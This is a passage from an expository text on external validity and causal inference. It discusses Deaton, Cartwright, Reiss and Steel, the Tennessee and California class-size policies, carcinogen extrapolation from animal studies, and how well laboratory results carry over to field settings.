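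How often factors occur together can matter more than how common each one is. Suppose tutoring adds 8 points for a child who has both a quiet room and a trained tutor, and nothing for anyone else. In the second city, half the children would have a quiet room and half would have a trained tutor. The average gain is 4 points if these are the same children, but zero if the quiet rooms are all in schools without trained tutors. A board that counted rooms and tutors separately couldn't tell which case applied. It also couldn't learn from the trial that quiet rooms matter if every school in the first city had them.

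Whether a cause can play the same role elsewhere depends on the wider structure around it. Deaton and Cartwright mention a Rube Goldberg machine in which flying a kite sharpens a pencil. Without the rest of the machine, flying a kite does not sharpen pencils. Social arrangements can be equally peculiar. For example, a trial that motivates people with the prospect of promotion is useless to a country whose political system fixes everyone's position.

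Thinking about structure can also give grounds for optimism. Many governments pay poor families on condition that they send their children to school or to a clinic. For this to work, parents must want the money and not object too strongly to schooling or vaccination, a staffed school or clinic must be nearby, and whoever runs the scheme must care about the families. These conditions hold in many countries, so Deaton and Cartwright aren't surprised that such payments often succeed. They cite 29 estimates of the effect on school attendance, all but four of them positive. But the estimates range from a loss of 8 percentage points to a gain of 38, so knowing that the conditions hold doesn't help much in predicting the size of the effect.

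### Smaller classes in Tennessee and California

In the 1980s, Tennessee's legislators could not agree on whether to outlaw large classes, but they agreed to study the question. Raudenbush (2018), in *On randomized experimentation in education*, recounts that earlier studies had produced mixed results. Some suggested that children learned more in large classes, almost certainly because better teachers attract more pupils. Tennessee therefore paid for a trial in 79 schools that randomly assigned kindergarten children and their teachers to large or small classes. Children in the small classes learned more reading and maths, and poor and minority children gained the most. Children from the small classes were also more likely to go to college.

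Chingos (2012) reports in *Class size and student outcomes* that laws to limit class sizes became especially popular after this trial. California passed one in 1996 that aimed to cut classes from kindergarten to third grade by about a third, from 30 children to 20. The state spent more than a billion dollars a year on it in the late 1990s.

Hardie and Cartwright (2012), in *Evidence alone is not enough*, say that the policy failed because California lacked support factors that Tennessee had. California introduced smaller classes everywhere at once, so schools had to hire many more teachers and took on people with less experience or training. They also needed more classrooms, so they took space from other activities that had helped children learn. Raudenbush adds that richer districts seem to have lured good teachers away from poorer ones. In the Tennessee trial, the lottery gave large and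 small classes teachers of similar average skill, and 79 schools were presumably too few to use up the state's supply of teachers.

Later evidence suggests that "failed" is too strong. In *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement*, Jepsen and Rivkin (2009) used year-to-year changes in class size, caused partly by the programme and partly by variation in enrolment, to separate the effect of smaller classes from that of the new teachers. They found that smaller classes raised achievement in maths and reading, but that the growing share of teachers with neither experience nor full certification reduced the benefit. In an earlier analysis, *What is the Tradeoff Between Smaller Classes and Teacher Quality?*, they found that average teacher quality appeared to have fallen in schools with mostly black pupils, cancelling some, and in some cases all, of the gain there.

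These findings suggest a different diagnosis. Hardie and Cartwright write as if small classes need good teachers before they can help at all. On Jepsen and Rivkin's account, small classes helped, but the policy also lowered the quality of teaching. If good teachers are a support factor, a school whose teachers are already inexperienced would gain nothing from smaller classes, but if the two effects are separate, it could gain as much as any other school. In either case, planners should have asked where the teachers would come from.

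### Nutrition programmes in Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh

The nutrition programme that worked in Tamil Nadu but failed in Bangladesh raises the question of whether it played the same causal role in both places. Hardie and Cartwright attribute the failure to the mother-in-law, who runs the household in Bangladesh and took control of the food or the money for it. She had not attended the programme's lessons and might give the food to her own sons instead of the young children.

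"Giving food to mothers" therefore did not play the same role in both places. "Giving food and lessons to whoever runs the household" might have done so, but it would have required a different programme in Bangladesh.

This explanation is plausible, but Hardie and Cartwright offer no measurements of who ate the food. Deliveries that were too small or never arrived would have produced the same disappointing result. Their explanation differs in predicting that children whose mothers lived apart from their mothers-in-law benefited, while children in shared households did not. If neither group benefited, the problem probably lay elsewhere. The case illustrates well how a causal role can fail to carry over, but without a comparison of the two groups, it is weak evidence that this is what went wrong in Bangladesh.

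### How to look for the missing premises

Hardie and Cartwright recommend several ways of finding out what a prediction depends on. They call the search for support factors horizontal search. It involves asking how the programme worked in the original place and what else it needed there. For California, this would have meant listing teachers and classrooms, then asking whether the state had enough of them.

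Vertical search means describing the cause more generally until the description applies in both places. In Bangladesh, officials would have moved from "mothers" to "the person in charge of the household's food". For tutoring, the board could start with "two sessions a week in groups of three with a tutor from the first city's agency", which is too specific to apply in its own schools. "Regular practice with someone who corrects mistakes" might apply in both cities and is still specific enough for the board to organise. "Better education" surely applies in both, but is too general to help the board decide what to buy. The right description is therefore the most specific one that still applies in the target, provided it also identifies what produced the effect in the trial. If tutoring helped mainly because it kept children away from noisy homes, the description about correcting mistakes would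 be wrong, even though it is suitably general.

The two searches depend on each other, as Hardie and Cartwright's example of security cameras in car parks shows. If cameras prevent theft by deterring thieves, they should be visible. If they work by helping police catch thieves in the act, they should be hidden, and officers must be close enough to make an arrest. Someone who hasn't decided how the cameras work doesn't know which support factors to look for.

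A third technique is the pre-mortem, in which the board imagines that the programme has already failed and asks why. Perhaps nobody suitable applied for the tutoring jobs, or the children who most needed help went home instead. Hardie and Cartwright suggest this mainly as a remedy for wishful thinking, because people may avoid asking whether there are enough teachers when they suspect the answer is no.

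They don't claim much theoretical standing for these techniques, and a search can find only what somebody thinks of. The shortage of teachers is easier to name now than it was in 1996, but anyone could have worked out in advance that a state cutting classes from 30 children to 20 would need 50% more teachers.

### What randomised trials cannot supply

Deaton and Cartwright's 2018 paper makes a broader case against relying on trials alone. Researchers can estimate an average effect from a randomised trial while assuming very little about how the treatment works. This helps them convince sceptics who might reject further assumptions, but it is a disadvantage when someone wants to use the result elsewhere, because that requires knowing why the treatment worked. A school board that wants to apply the result, for example, has to make the assumptions that the researchers avoided.

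Repeating the trial does not necessarily help. Deaton and Cartwright borrow Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken that expects food whenever the farmer appears, and is right every morning until Christmas, when he kills it. A randomised trial of the farmer's visits would have supported the chicken's expectation. The chicken needed some understanding of why farmers keep chickens to predict that the visits would not always bring food.

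They also think that people underrate trials when they ask only whether a result holds elsewhere, because a result can help to predict something quite different. Suppose a trial finds that a new way of using fertiliser raises cocoa yields and farmers' incomes. If all cocoa farmers adopted it, the price might fall so far that their incomes dropped. The trial would still be useful to an economist predicting this, because she needs to know how much more cocoa they would produce.

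Sometimes a little theory is enough to get from the trial to the answer. In the RAND Health Experiment, American families got cheaper medical care for a limited time, but policy makers wanted to know what people would do if care were permanently cheaper. A temporary discount is a reason to see the doctor now rather than later, so it may exaggerate the response. The economist Kenneth Arrow divided time into two periods and wrote the permanent response in the first one as

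S = s₁₁ + s₁₂,

where s₁₁ is the effect on care in period 1 of a lower price in period 1, and s₁₂ is the effect on care in period 1 of a lower price in period 2. The trial reveals only s₁₁. But researchers can keep recording people's visits after the discount ends, which gives s₂₁, the effect of the earlier price on later care. Standard economic theory implies that s₁₂ equals s₂₁, once one sets aside the fact that a discount also makes people richer. If the discount led to 10 extra visits while it lasted and 3 fewer afterwards, the permanent response would be 10 − 3, or 7. The calculation is only as good as the theory, but anyone who used the figure of 10 would also be making an assumption, namely that people don't shift their visits.

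Local experience may also be more useful than an average. Deaton and Cartwright imagine two similar schools, St Joseph's and St Mary's, in a trial of a classroom innovation that succeeds on average but that St Joseph's judges a failure. Deaton and Cartwright suggest that St Mary's should send someone to St Joseph's to find out why, even though many researchers would dismiss one school's experience as an anecdote.

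### Replies from defenders of trials

Raudenbush agrees with much of this, and considers California's use of the Tennessee trial a misapplication. He still defends randomised trials because, without random assignment, researchers have to assume that they have measured every relevant difference between those who get a new programme and those who don't. American education had hardly any randomised trials before 2002, and he doesn't want to return to that time. The history of class sizes supports him, since without the Tennessee trial legislators might have gone on believing that large classes do no harm.

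He also points out that many education trials now run at several sites, so researchers can test explanations of why a programme works better at some than at others. Such tests could reveal support factors that vary between sites. They wouldn't have revealed California's problem, because a teacher shortage that arises only when a whole state is hiring would not have appeared at any site.

In *Comments On*, his 2018 reply to Deaton and Cartwright, the economist Guido Imbens is more optimistic about current practice. He regards the spread of randomised experiments as part of a "credibility revolution", in which economists since the late 1980s have paid much more attention to what justifies a causal conclusion. He thinks this has greatly improved empirical work, and would be disappointed if their criticism led researchers away from it.

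In *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials*, Deaton and Cartwright (2018) answer that a focus on design can lead researchers to measure what the design allows instead of what they wanted to know. They also doubt that the results are as credible as Imbens thinks. The economist Alwyn Young used a stricter test to reanalyse 53 papers that reported randomised trials. For 30 to 40 per cent of the individual effects reported as significant, he could not rule out that the treatment had no effect on anyone. Raudenbush suggests that researchers describe their samples in enough detail for informed readers to judge where a result applies. Deaton and Cartwright reply that readers first need to know which details are causally relevant.

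Imbens could be right about the progress economists have made, but that progress wouldn't help the school board much, because better designs mostly strengthen the claim that tutoring worked in the first city. The board still needs that claim. California's mistake was to rely on the trial alone.

The two sides may disagree less than their tone suggests. Innovations for Poverty Action (2009), which promotes trials in poor countries, commented on an earlier exchange between Deaton and Imbens. It suspected that Deaton would welcome more trials and objected only to people who dismiss all other evidence. Deaton later wrote in *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited* that proponents and critics had learned from one another, "at least to an extent".

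### Making the target resemble the experiment

If a support factor is missing, the board could supply it. Suppose tutoring costs 100 per child and works only for the quarter of the city's children who would have both a quiet room and a trained tutor. The programme would then cost 400 for each child it helped. Providing both for every child, at an extra 60 each, would reduce that to 160. The board could therefore gain much more by changing the schools than by accurately predicting how little tutoring would achieve in them as they are.

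Guala describes this strategy, which Reiss calls external validity by engineering. His example is the US government's spectrum auctions, in which companies bid for the right to use certain radio frequencies. The Federal Communications Commission, which ran the auctions, had to choose the rules. The possible rules were too complicated for theorists to predict definitely how bidders would behave, so experimenters tested different sets in the laboratory. The commission then built the real auctions around the rules that had worked best.

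Here the target did not exist when the experiments took place, so the designers could make its mechanism resemble the laboratory's and didn't have to find out whether it already did. They also didn't need to know which rules produced the success, as long as they copied all of them. This avoids much of the difficulty of vertical search.

Reiss points out several limits. The strategy is useful for designing new institutions but not for explaining existing ones, so it could not have shown whether aflatoxin causes cancer in people. It also works only if someone can build an institution that closely matches the experiment. Even then, some differences between the laboratory and the world will remain, and any of them might matter. For instance, a commission can copy the rules of an auction but not the bidders, and companies with a lot of money at stake might look harder for ways around the rules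 than people in a laboratory would.

Auctions are an unusually favourable case, because an auction consists largely of its rules and the commission could write them. A school board controls much less. It can set the size of the groups, find quiet rooms and train tutors, but it can't choose what language children speak at home or make qualified people apply for jobs. It could, however, start with a few schools and expand only as fast as it could train tutors, which would give it a better chance of keeping the conditions under which tutoring worked in the first city. California gave up that advantage when it reduced class sizes across the whole state at once.

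## Reiss's case against external validity

Cartwright starts with a programme that worked somewhere and asks what else has to be true for it to work here. Reiss thinks researchers should start with the target, and he argues for this in *Against external validity*, which came out online in 2018 and in a 2019 issue of *Synthese*. He claims that thinking about causal inference in terms of internal and external validity "encourages bad evidential reasoning" because it suggests that researchers can't show a causal claim to be externally valid for a target unless they first establish a similar claim about an experimental study system.

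The suggestion is false, because the school board could study its own schools to find out whether tutoring works there. Reiss accepts that existing methods of extrapolation are useful where their conditions hold, but he objects to treating them as the normal way to learn about a target.

### Why study a stand-in first?

The argument has roughly these steps:

1. The only good reason to study a stand-in before the target is that researchers can experiment on the stand-in, and that experiments are more reliable than other methods.
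2. Anyone who gives this reason treats experiments as reliable in themselves, and derives conclusions about targets from their results.
3. No real experiment is reliable in itself.
4. Even if one were, extrapolation would pass on too little of its reliability.
5. Therefore, first experimenting on a stand-in is usually a poor way to justify a conclusion about the target.

Reiss uses the term "experimentalism" for the view that randomised experiments are the gold standard of causal inference. Conservative experimentalists trust only randomised experiments, while liberal ones rank other methods by how closely they resemble a randomised experiment.

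Reiss supports the first step with a calculation. Suppose the best direct study of the target would give a hypothesis about it a probability p of 0.7. An experiment on a stand-in would give the same hypothesis about the stand-in a probability q, and the inference from stand-in to target has reliability r. Reiss concludes that extrapolating is worthwhile only if r × q is greater than p. Even if r is 0.85, which he considers generous, q has to be above 0.82. Someone who extrapolates must therefore think experiments are very reliable. Reiss adds that a person doesn't strictly have to be an experimentalist to think in terms of external validity, but he finds it difficult to see what else would motivate it.

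There is another motive, because researchers don't have to choose between the two kinds of study. Suppose a hypothesis starts at 50 per cent. A direct study alone would raise it to 70 per cent, and an extrapolation alone would raise it to only 60. By Reiss's rule, nobody should bother with the extrapolation. But if the two sources of evidence err independently, the odds after both are

(0.7/0.3) × (0.6/0.4) = 3.5,

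which is a probability of 78 per cent. The stand-in is worth studying even though it is the weaker source, and this doesn't depend on any belief in a gold standard. The aflatoxin research combined evidence in this way.

In the second step, Reiss describes experimentalism as foundationalist. A foundationalist about methods holds that certain methods are reliable in all circumstances, that their results are therefore basic, and that any other belief must be derived from those results. Reiss points out that Donald Campbell, who introduced the term "external validity", was an experimentalist. The Campbell Collaboration, which is named after him and reviews evidence on social policy, follows experimentalist principles.

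Campbell, however, is an awkward example of a foundationalist. He and Stanley wanted researchers to check each experiment against their list of threats to validity, which is quite close to Reiss's own advice to rule out rival explanations. In *A Pragmatist Theory of Evidence*, Reiss (2015) considers the objection that experimentalists are really pragmatists with a narrow view of good evidence. He disagrees, but says he can't offer a full empirical study of what scientists believe. That leaves a gap in his argument, because whether a way of thinking encourages bad reasoning is partly an empirical question. Simple induction from trials is an example of the habit he has in mind, but one example doesn't show how common the habit is.

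Reiss is more convincing when he denies that real experiments are reliable in themselves. He compares them with what the philosopher James Woodward calls an ideal intervention. Such an intervention fixes the supposed cause by itself, overriding whatever else usually influences it. It affects the outcome only through that cause, and it is independent of the outcome's other causes. A perfect randomised trial would satisfy these conditions, but an actual one may not. Chance can leave the groups unbalanced, participants can guess which treatment they are getting, people in the control group can obtain the treatment elsewhere, and more people may drop out of one group than the other. In the tutoring trial, a family that lost the draw could hire a tutor. To trust the result, the department needs to know enough about this particular trial to have reason to believe that such things didn't happen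 often enough to matter.

An experimentalist can accept everything Reiss says about the flaws of real trials and still prefer a randomised trial when one is possible. Reiss himself says that good experiments are often reliable because they eliminate many rival explanations at once.

The last step before Reiss's conclusion is too general, because how much of an experiment's reliability carries over to the target depends on the stand-in and the claim. Rats turned out to be a good model for aflatoxin's effects in humans, and mice a bad one. Reiss's argument is still right that an experiment's certainty doesn't carry over automatically and that researchers don't always need an experiment on a stand-in. Cartwright would agree with both points.

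### Support and warrant

Reiss's alternative begins with a hypothesis about the target, such as "smoking causes lung cancer in people". Researchers then ask what they should expect to observe if it is true, and what else could explain those observations.

He separates two things that people call evidence. Support is any piece of information that is relevant to a hypothesis, while warrant is the degree to which the whole body of evidence justifies it. A detective who finds that a suspect has no alibi has collected some support for the suspect's guilt, but she need not believe yet that he did it. Support can be direct or indirect:

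- Direct support is a pattern in the data that researchers are entitled to expect if the hypothesis is true.
- Indirect support is a pattern that conflicts with what they would expect if a rival explanation of the existing support were true.

"Entitled to expect" is weaker than "able to deduce". The hypothesis that a coin is biased doesn't imply that it will land heads 50 times in a row, but such a run still supports it. A cause may be uncorrelated with its effect if it works along two paths that cancel each other out. Researchers rely on background knowledge to decide what to expect. In biomedicine and social science, they usually expect to find a correlation between a cause and its effect, and some process that connects the two.

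Each piece of indirect support could have a rival explanation of its own, so checking could go on forever. Reiss ends the regress with a default rule that scientists may accept one another's findings unless they have a specific reason for doubt. They need to check a finding less if the effect is large, if its timing and form match the hypothesis, and if few assumptions separate the data from the result. They should also consider the resources further checking would take. Simple induction, which Reiss criticizes, is also a default rule, but it extends a study's result to different people, whereas his rule concerns whether the study is right about the people it studied.

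How strongly a hypothesis is warranted depends on which rival hypotheses researchers have ruled out. Reiss gives more weight to "salient" rivals, which are those with direct support of their own. Every grade of warrant in the table also requires direct support for the hypothesis itself.

| Grade of warrant | Rival explanations that the evidence rules out |
|---|---|
| Proof | All relevant ones |
| Strong | All salient ones and some others |
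| Moderate | Most, including some salient ones |
| Weak | Some |

"Proof" here is fallible, since someone may later think of a rival hypothesis nobody had considered. Reiss accepts that a hypothesis could count as proved even if the true explanation hasn't occurred to anyone.

The grades also depend on how researchers count rivals. "A gene causes both smoking and cancer" could count as one rival or as a separate rival for each gene. The table is best read as a rough ranking.

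### Smoking and lung cancer

In the early 1950s, the main direct evidence that smoking causes lung cancer was a correlation between the two. Most of this evidence came from studies that compared the smoking habits of lung cancer patients with those of people without the disease. Critics proposed several other explanations for the correlation.

One explanation was that doctors had often misdiagnosed other diseases, such as tuberculosis, as lung cancer, so the apparent increase in lung cancer might not have been real. An error of only 11 per cent in diagnosing tuberculosis would have been enough to explain it. But Alexander Gilliam showed in 1955 that if lung cancer had not become more common, the diagnostic error would have been 3 per cent among people aged 35 to 44 and 59 per cent among those aged 75 or older, and would also have differed between men and women. Doctors may well make more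 mistakes with older patients, but a twentyfold difference is implausible. Gilliam needed only simple averages to reach this conclusion.

Another rival explanation concerned the comparison group. Many studies had used other hospital patients, whose smoking habits might differ from the general public's. The statistician Joseph Berkson warned that this could bias the results. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill avoided the problem by sending a questionnaire about smoking to 40,000 British doctors in 1951 and recording the causes of any later deaths. By 1956 they had calculated that smoking 25 or more cigarettes a day multiplied the odds of dying from lung cancer by about 24.

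The most serious rival hypothesis came from Ronald Fisher, one of the statisticians to whom Reiss traces experimentalism. Fisher suggested that some genetic factor made people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. This hypothesis was salient because identical twins had more similar smoking habits than other twins, even when they had grown up apart.

Several patterns counted against Fisher's genetic explanation. Moderate smokers had nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and people who smoked more than two packs a day had at least 60 times the risk. (Reiss's later article gives 6,000 times, probably a slip for 6,000 per cent.) If smoking were harmless and a gene multiplied the risk by k, smokers could have at most k times the risk of non-smokers, even if every smoker had the gene and no non-smoker did. Nobody knew of a gene with so large an effect. Blood group, which is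 inherited, made a difference of only 27 per cent (k = 1.27). People who gave up smoking also reduced their risk, although their genes stayed the same. And lung cancer became more common among men decades before it did among women, so Fisher would have needed a mutation that spread first in men and then in women.

On Reiss's account, this evidence justified the conclusion without a randomised trial or any prior finding in animals. That refutes the conservative experimentalist. It also shows that researchers can be well justified in a claim about people without first establishing a similar claim about another species.

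Reiss's smoking example does not show that researchers can do without external validity altogether. Doll and Hill studied British doctors, but the hypothesis was about people in general. Extrapolating from doctors to everyone else was easy because there was little reason to think that doctors' lungs were unusual, but it was still necessary. Reiss shows how researchers can avoid extrapolating from animals to humans, which is a narrower result than his title suggests.

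### Four uses for animal experiments

Reiss doesn't want toxicologists to ignore animals. He describes four ways in which animal experiments and other comparisons can help them without extrapolation.

An animal experiment can suggest a hypothesis. Most carcinogens (agents that cause cancer) are first suspected because of human cases, for instance when factory doctors notice several cases of the same cancer. But for some, including mustard gas and the hormone drug diethylstilbestrol, the evidence from animals came first. Reiss says that such a finding gives no support for the hypothesis, because it only leads someone to investigate. But it is hard to see why the investigation would be worth the money unless the finding made the hypothesis at least a little more likely.

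An animal experiment can also provide direct support if researchers have a bridge principle, background knowledge that makes a finding about one system relevant to a hypothesis about another. Reiss takes his principle from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), whose working groups judge how strong the evidence is that an agent causes cancer. According to the 2006 preamble to IARC's monographs, all known human carcinogens that researchers had adequately tested in animals had caused cancer in at least one species. Someone who supposes that a new substance causes cancer in people should therefore expect it to cause cancer in some animal species too. Reiss argues that it makes no difference whether the animal is a good model or shares the relevant mechanism with people.

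A third use is to make a hypothesis more specific. "Vinyl chloride causes cancer" is hard to test, because cancers have many sites and each site has many possible causes. In experiments on mice and rats, vinyl chloride caused angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer that starts in the blood vessels. Researchers later found the same cancer in people exposed to the chemical. Because angiosarcoma of the liver is extremely rare, other explanations are unlikely. For example (the numbers are invented), if a group of workers would normally have 50 cases of a common cancer, three more would mean little, but three cases of a cancer with only 0.001 expected could hardly be due to chance.

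This is Reiss's best example. Researchers used the rodent results to decide where to look, and the human cases then supported the hypothesis, much as in the sunscreen example. The method doesn't always work so well, because a substance may cause cancer at one site in rats and at another in people. According to the current IARC preamble, inferring a possible human hazard from animal studies does not imply that tumours will occur at the same sites. Researchers should therefore treat the tumour site in animals as a clue, since looking only at the liver could miss a cancer elsewhere.

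Finally, researchers can draw an analogy with a known carcinogen. Polybrominated biphenyls (PBBs) are industrial chemicals with much the same structure as polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), which are known carcinogens, but they contain bromine instead of chlorine. Reiss quotes IARC's *Polychlorinated Biphenyls and Polybrominated Biphenyls* (2016), which predicted that PBBs would probably do harm through many of the same pathways. He regards this as different from extrapolation because the analogy changes the cause rather than the population.

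The distinction is real, but the analogy still falls under external validity, which also covers differences between treatments. Someone who infers that PBBs cause cancer from the fact that PCBs do has to ask whether bromine makes a relevant difference, just as the school board has to ask whether less experienced tutors do.

The analogy was not the stated reason for listing PBBs as a hazard in the United States either. *Polybrominated Biphenyls (PBBs)*, a profile in the US Report on Carcinogens, calls a commercial mixture of them "reasonably anticipated to be a human carcinogen" because of sufficient evidence in animals. The mixture caused liver cancer in mice and rats of both sexes. Inferring a human hazard from these results is ordinary extrapolation. Reiss may be right that nobody needed it, but the listing was based on it.

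### What a positive animal test is worth

IARC has since weakened the bridge principle. Its preamble (IARC 2019), which it still referred to in 2026, says that "most" human carcinogens adequately studied in animals have given positive results in at least one species. The stronger claim also appears in *Long-term chemical carcinogenesis bioassays predict human cancer hazards*, which states that the animal findings agree for every known human carcinogen with adequate tests.

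The change from "all" to "most" weakens Reiss's argument only a little, since people can be entitled to expect something that is only probable. It matters more for negative results. If all human carcinogens caused cancer in some animal species, a substance that caused none in any species could not be a human carcinogen, but that conclusion doesn't follow if only most of them do.

A more serious problem is that the principle says nothing about substances that are harmless to people. Suppose 10 per cent of the substances that a laboratory tests cause cancer in people, and that all of these also cause cancer in at least one animal species. Let f be the proportion of the other substances that do so too, which is the false-positive rate. After a positive result, the probability that a substance causes cancer in people is

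0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9·f).

| False-positive rate (f) | Probability after a positive result |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 1 | 10% |

In the last row, the bridge principle is true without exception, but researchers learn nothing from a positive result. The result still counts as direct support under Reiss's definition, because researchers would be entitled to expect it if the hypothesis were true.

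The words "at least one species" make this worse. Suppose a substance that is harmless to people has a 30 per cent chance of causing cancer in any given species, independently of the others. The false-positive rate is then 30 per cent if toxicologists test one species, 51 per cent if they test two, and 83 per cent if they test five. Testing more species also makes a real carcinogen more likely to be detected, so the bridge principle becomes safer, but a single positive result becomes less informative.

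Reiss has an answer, because he insists that direct support alone gives no warrant. After a positive test in rats, researchers have to rule out the rival explanation that the substance causes cancer in rats but not in people. They can do this without considering rats if they have good data on people. Otherwise, they have to find out whether the substance acts in rats through a process that people share, or how often rats get cancer from substances that are harmless to people. Both questions concern how well rats represent people, which Reiss said researchers could ignore.

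The false-positive rate is also hard to estimate. IARC tends to evaluate agents that somebody already suspects, so its records contain few substances that are clearly harmless. IARC also says that studies that follow people for much less than about 30 years after exposure can't provide evidence that an agent doesn't cause cancer.

The bridge principle is itself a kind of extrapolation. It summarises what happened with known carcinogens, and researchers apply it to a substance not yet known to be one. The known carcinogens may be unusual, because epidemiologists can more easily identify those that have large effects or to which many people have been exposed, and these substances might also be more likely to cause cancer in animals. Applying the principle to a substance with a small effect assumes that the size of the effect doesn't matter. Reiss could reply that his framework allows such background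 knowledge until someone gives a specific reason to doubt it, but the possible difference between strong and weak carcinogens is one.

Reiss relies on a record of how often results in animals and people have agreed for other substances, so he does not have to show that rats resemble people in how they respond to one particular substance. That rate of agreement may be easier to establish, but it is still a fact about how alike animals and people are.

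### When there are no data on people

The smoking researchers had decades of data on millions of smokers, but no comparable data exist for many chemicals. Knight, Bailey and Balcombe (2006), in *Animal Carcinogenicity Studies*, looked at 160 chemicals in a US Environmental Protection Agency database for which there were animal data but not even limited data on human exposure.

Reiss's method gives little help with such a chemical. A positive animal test would be direct support, but researchers would have no human data to rule out rival explanations, so the hypothesis might not have even weak warrant. IARC would go further, since its preamble allows a working group to classify an agent as "possibly carcinogenic to humans" on animal evidence alone. The group can generally raise this to "probably carcinogenic" if studies of human cells or tissues also give strong evidence that the agent has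 key characteristics of carcinogens. These labels describe the strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk.

A regulator may have good reason to act even on weak evidence. Suppose that banning a harmless chemical would cost 1 unit, while permitting a harmful one would cost 6. She should ban the chemical if the probability p that it is harmful satisfies

6p > 1 − p,

which means that p must be above 1/7, or about 14 per cent. With the earlier numbers and a false-positive rate of one half, a positive test raises the probability from 10 to 18 per cent and should change her decision. Reiss agrees that standards should vary with the stakes. But his grades of warrant don't distinguish 10 per cent from 18, and a regulator can calculate the difference only if she has some estimate of how reliable the animal test is. He rejects precise probabilities for this sort of reasoning as unrealistic.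 The numbers here are certainly invented, but a regulator who refuses to estimate them still has to decide whether a positive test is enough.

The school board faces the same difficulty, since its schools have never run the programme. It could follow Reiss and start from the hypothesis that tutoring would raise its own children's scores, then check its homework clubs for the pattern of improvement by topic that corrected practice would produce. This is good advice, because it keeps the board's attention on its own schools. But the board expects this pattern only because it thinks tutoring works through corrected practice, and it thinks so partly because of the first city's trial. The board is therefore using the trial as background knowledge, and still has to ask whether the trial applies to its schools.

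### Steel and the mice

Reiss says he doesn't accuse any philosopher of believing in foundationalism, but he thinks some make themselves "complicit in poor reasoning about target systems" by trying to justify what experimentalist scientists do. Steel is an obvious candidate, since Reiss discusses Steel's comparative process tracing as one of the standard solutions. Reiss thinks this method requires more knowledge of mechanisms than researchers usually have, especially in social science.

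Whether or not that is right, Steel doesn't need to be an experimentalist. His main case begins with a hypothesis about people, that aflatoxin causes liver cancer in them, and nobody treated the rat experiments as the foundation for deriving everything else. The case translates easily into Reiss's terms. The higher rate of cancer among exposed people is direct support. Hepatitis B is a salient rival explanation, and the association remained after researchers accounted for infection, which is indirect support.

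Unlike Reiss's bridge principle, Steel's account also explains why it matters which species develops cancer. Under the principle, the cancers in rats are enough to provide direct support, and the lack of cancer in mice is irrelevant. But if the mice had developed cancer and the rats had not, the support would have been the same under the principle. Toxicologists would have had good reason to treat the two cases differently, because people process the toxin more like rats than like mice. They could know this only by comparing mechanisms.

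IARC, from which Reiss takes his bridge principle, also considers whether animals and people share the relevant mechanism, at least when there is reason to think they don't. If there is strong evidence that an agent causes cancer in animals through a mechanism that does not operate in people, a working group discounts those tumours. An agent with no other evidence against it is then generally labelled "not classifiable".

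### Stronger bridge principles

At the end of his article, Reiss concedes that animal evidence can sometimes help to justify a hypothesis about people. He notes that, under IARC's rules, sufficient evidence in animals can raise an agent with limited human evidence from "possibly" to "probably" carcinogenic. He surveyed many of the monographs and found that such upgrades were very rare, particularly in the older ones. He explains that an upgrade requires a stronger bridge principle than the claim that human carcinogens also cause cancer in some animal.

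A stronger principle would have to limit false positives. It might say, for example, that a substance usually causes cancer in people if it damages DNA in rats and human cells process it in the same way. Suppose that 80 per cent of human carcinogens in some group of chemicals fit this description, but only 5 per cent of the other chemicals in the group do. If 10 per cent of the group are human carcinogens, then finding that a chemical fits raises the probability that it is one from 10 per cent to

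0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045) = 0.64.

The principle misses some carcinogens that the weaker one would identify, but it provides much better evidence about those it does identify. Comparative process tracing is one way to arrive at a principle of this kind. Reiss says that better bridge principles might give animal evidence a larger role in justifying hypotheses, and that researchers could recast some of the existing strategies for extrapolation within his framework. He leaves this to a later paper.

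Some evidence also supports principles about amounts. The US National Academies cite research in which estimates of carcinogens' potency based on animal data correlated highly with estimates based on human data. The correlation was found only for the few chemicals with both kinds of data. Comparing potency also requires chemicals that cause cancer in people, so even a perfect correlation would not show how many substances cause cancer only in animals.

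IARC's current rules give more weight to analogies between substances than to analogies between species. An agent can be classified as "probably carcinogenic" solely on strong evidence that the way it acts places it in a class that includes a known or probable human carcinogen. Sufficient evidence in animals alone generally leads only to "possibly carcinogenic". This fits Reiss's view that a bridge principle based on a well-understood mechanism is worth more than a record of positive tests alone.

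Reiss has also worked on extrapolation himself, co-writing the 2019 article on latent classes with van Eersel and Koppenol-Gonzalez. Their assumption that people who fit a class will respond like its members is also a bridge principle, and a much stronger one than IARC's.

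## How often experimental results have carried over

The school board could also ask how often results like the first city's have carried over. Reiss's bridge principle relies on such a record for carcinogens. Psychologists and economists have compiled other records by comparing studies of the same effect in different settings.

### From the laboratory to the field

Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999), in *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, compared effects that psychologists had studied both in the laboratory and in the field (more natural settings such as workplaces and classrooms). They took 38 pairs of average effects from 21 meta-analyses. The correlation between the laboratory and field effects was 0.73, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

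Laboratory and field results for the same effect could still differ widely. People worked less hard in groups than alone in both settings, but the difference was 0.47 standard deviations in the laboratory and 0.25 in the field. Ingratiating behaviour improved people's evaluations by 0.38 standard deviations in the laboratory but slightly lowered them in the field.

Anderson and colleagues concluded that laboratory research was doing well on external validity. They also gave two reasons why the correlation might be so high, neither of which applies to a single new experiment. Averaging many studies cancels out the peculiarities of each one, and researchers usually write meta-analyses only about topics on which many studies have already succeeded.

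Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, repeated the comparison with 217 pairs from 82 meta-analyses. The overall correlation was almost the same, at 0.71 without one extreme pair and 0.64 with it. But it varied a great deal between branches of psychology, and between large and small effects. (Industrial–organisational psychologists study people at work.)

| Laboratory effects | Correlation with field effects | Share that changed sign in the field |
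|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 14% |
| Industrial–organisational psychology | 0.89 | 3% |
| Social psychology | 0.53 | 26% |
| Small effects | 0.47 | 23% |
| Medium effects | 0.56 | 6% |
| Large effects | 0.83 | 3% |

Social psychologists' results carry over less well partly because they study more small effects. Small effects change sign more often, since a small difference between settings is enough to reverse them.

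Laboratory and field effects can be highly correlated and still differ in size. If every field effect were half the laboratory one, the correlation would be 1. Mitchell, who expressed each effect as a correlation, found that laboratory and field effects differed by only 0.01 on average, but the standard deviation of the differences was 0.18, slightly more than the average effect (0.17). If the differences were normally distributed, about a third of field effects would differ from the corresponding laboratory average by more than 0.18.

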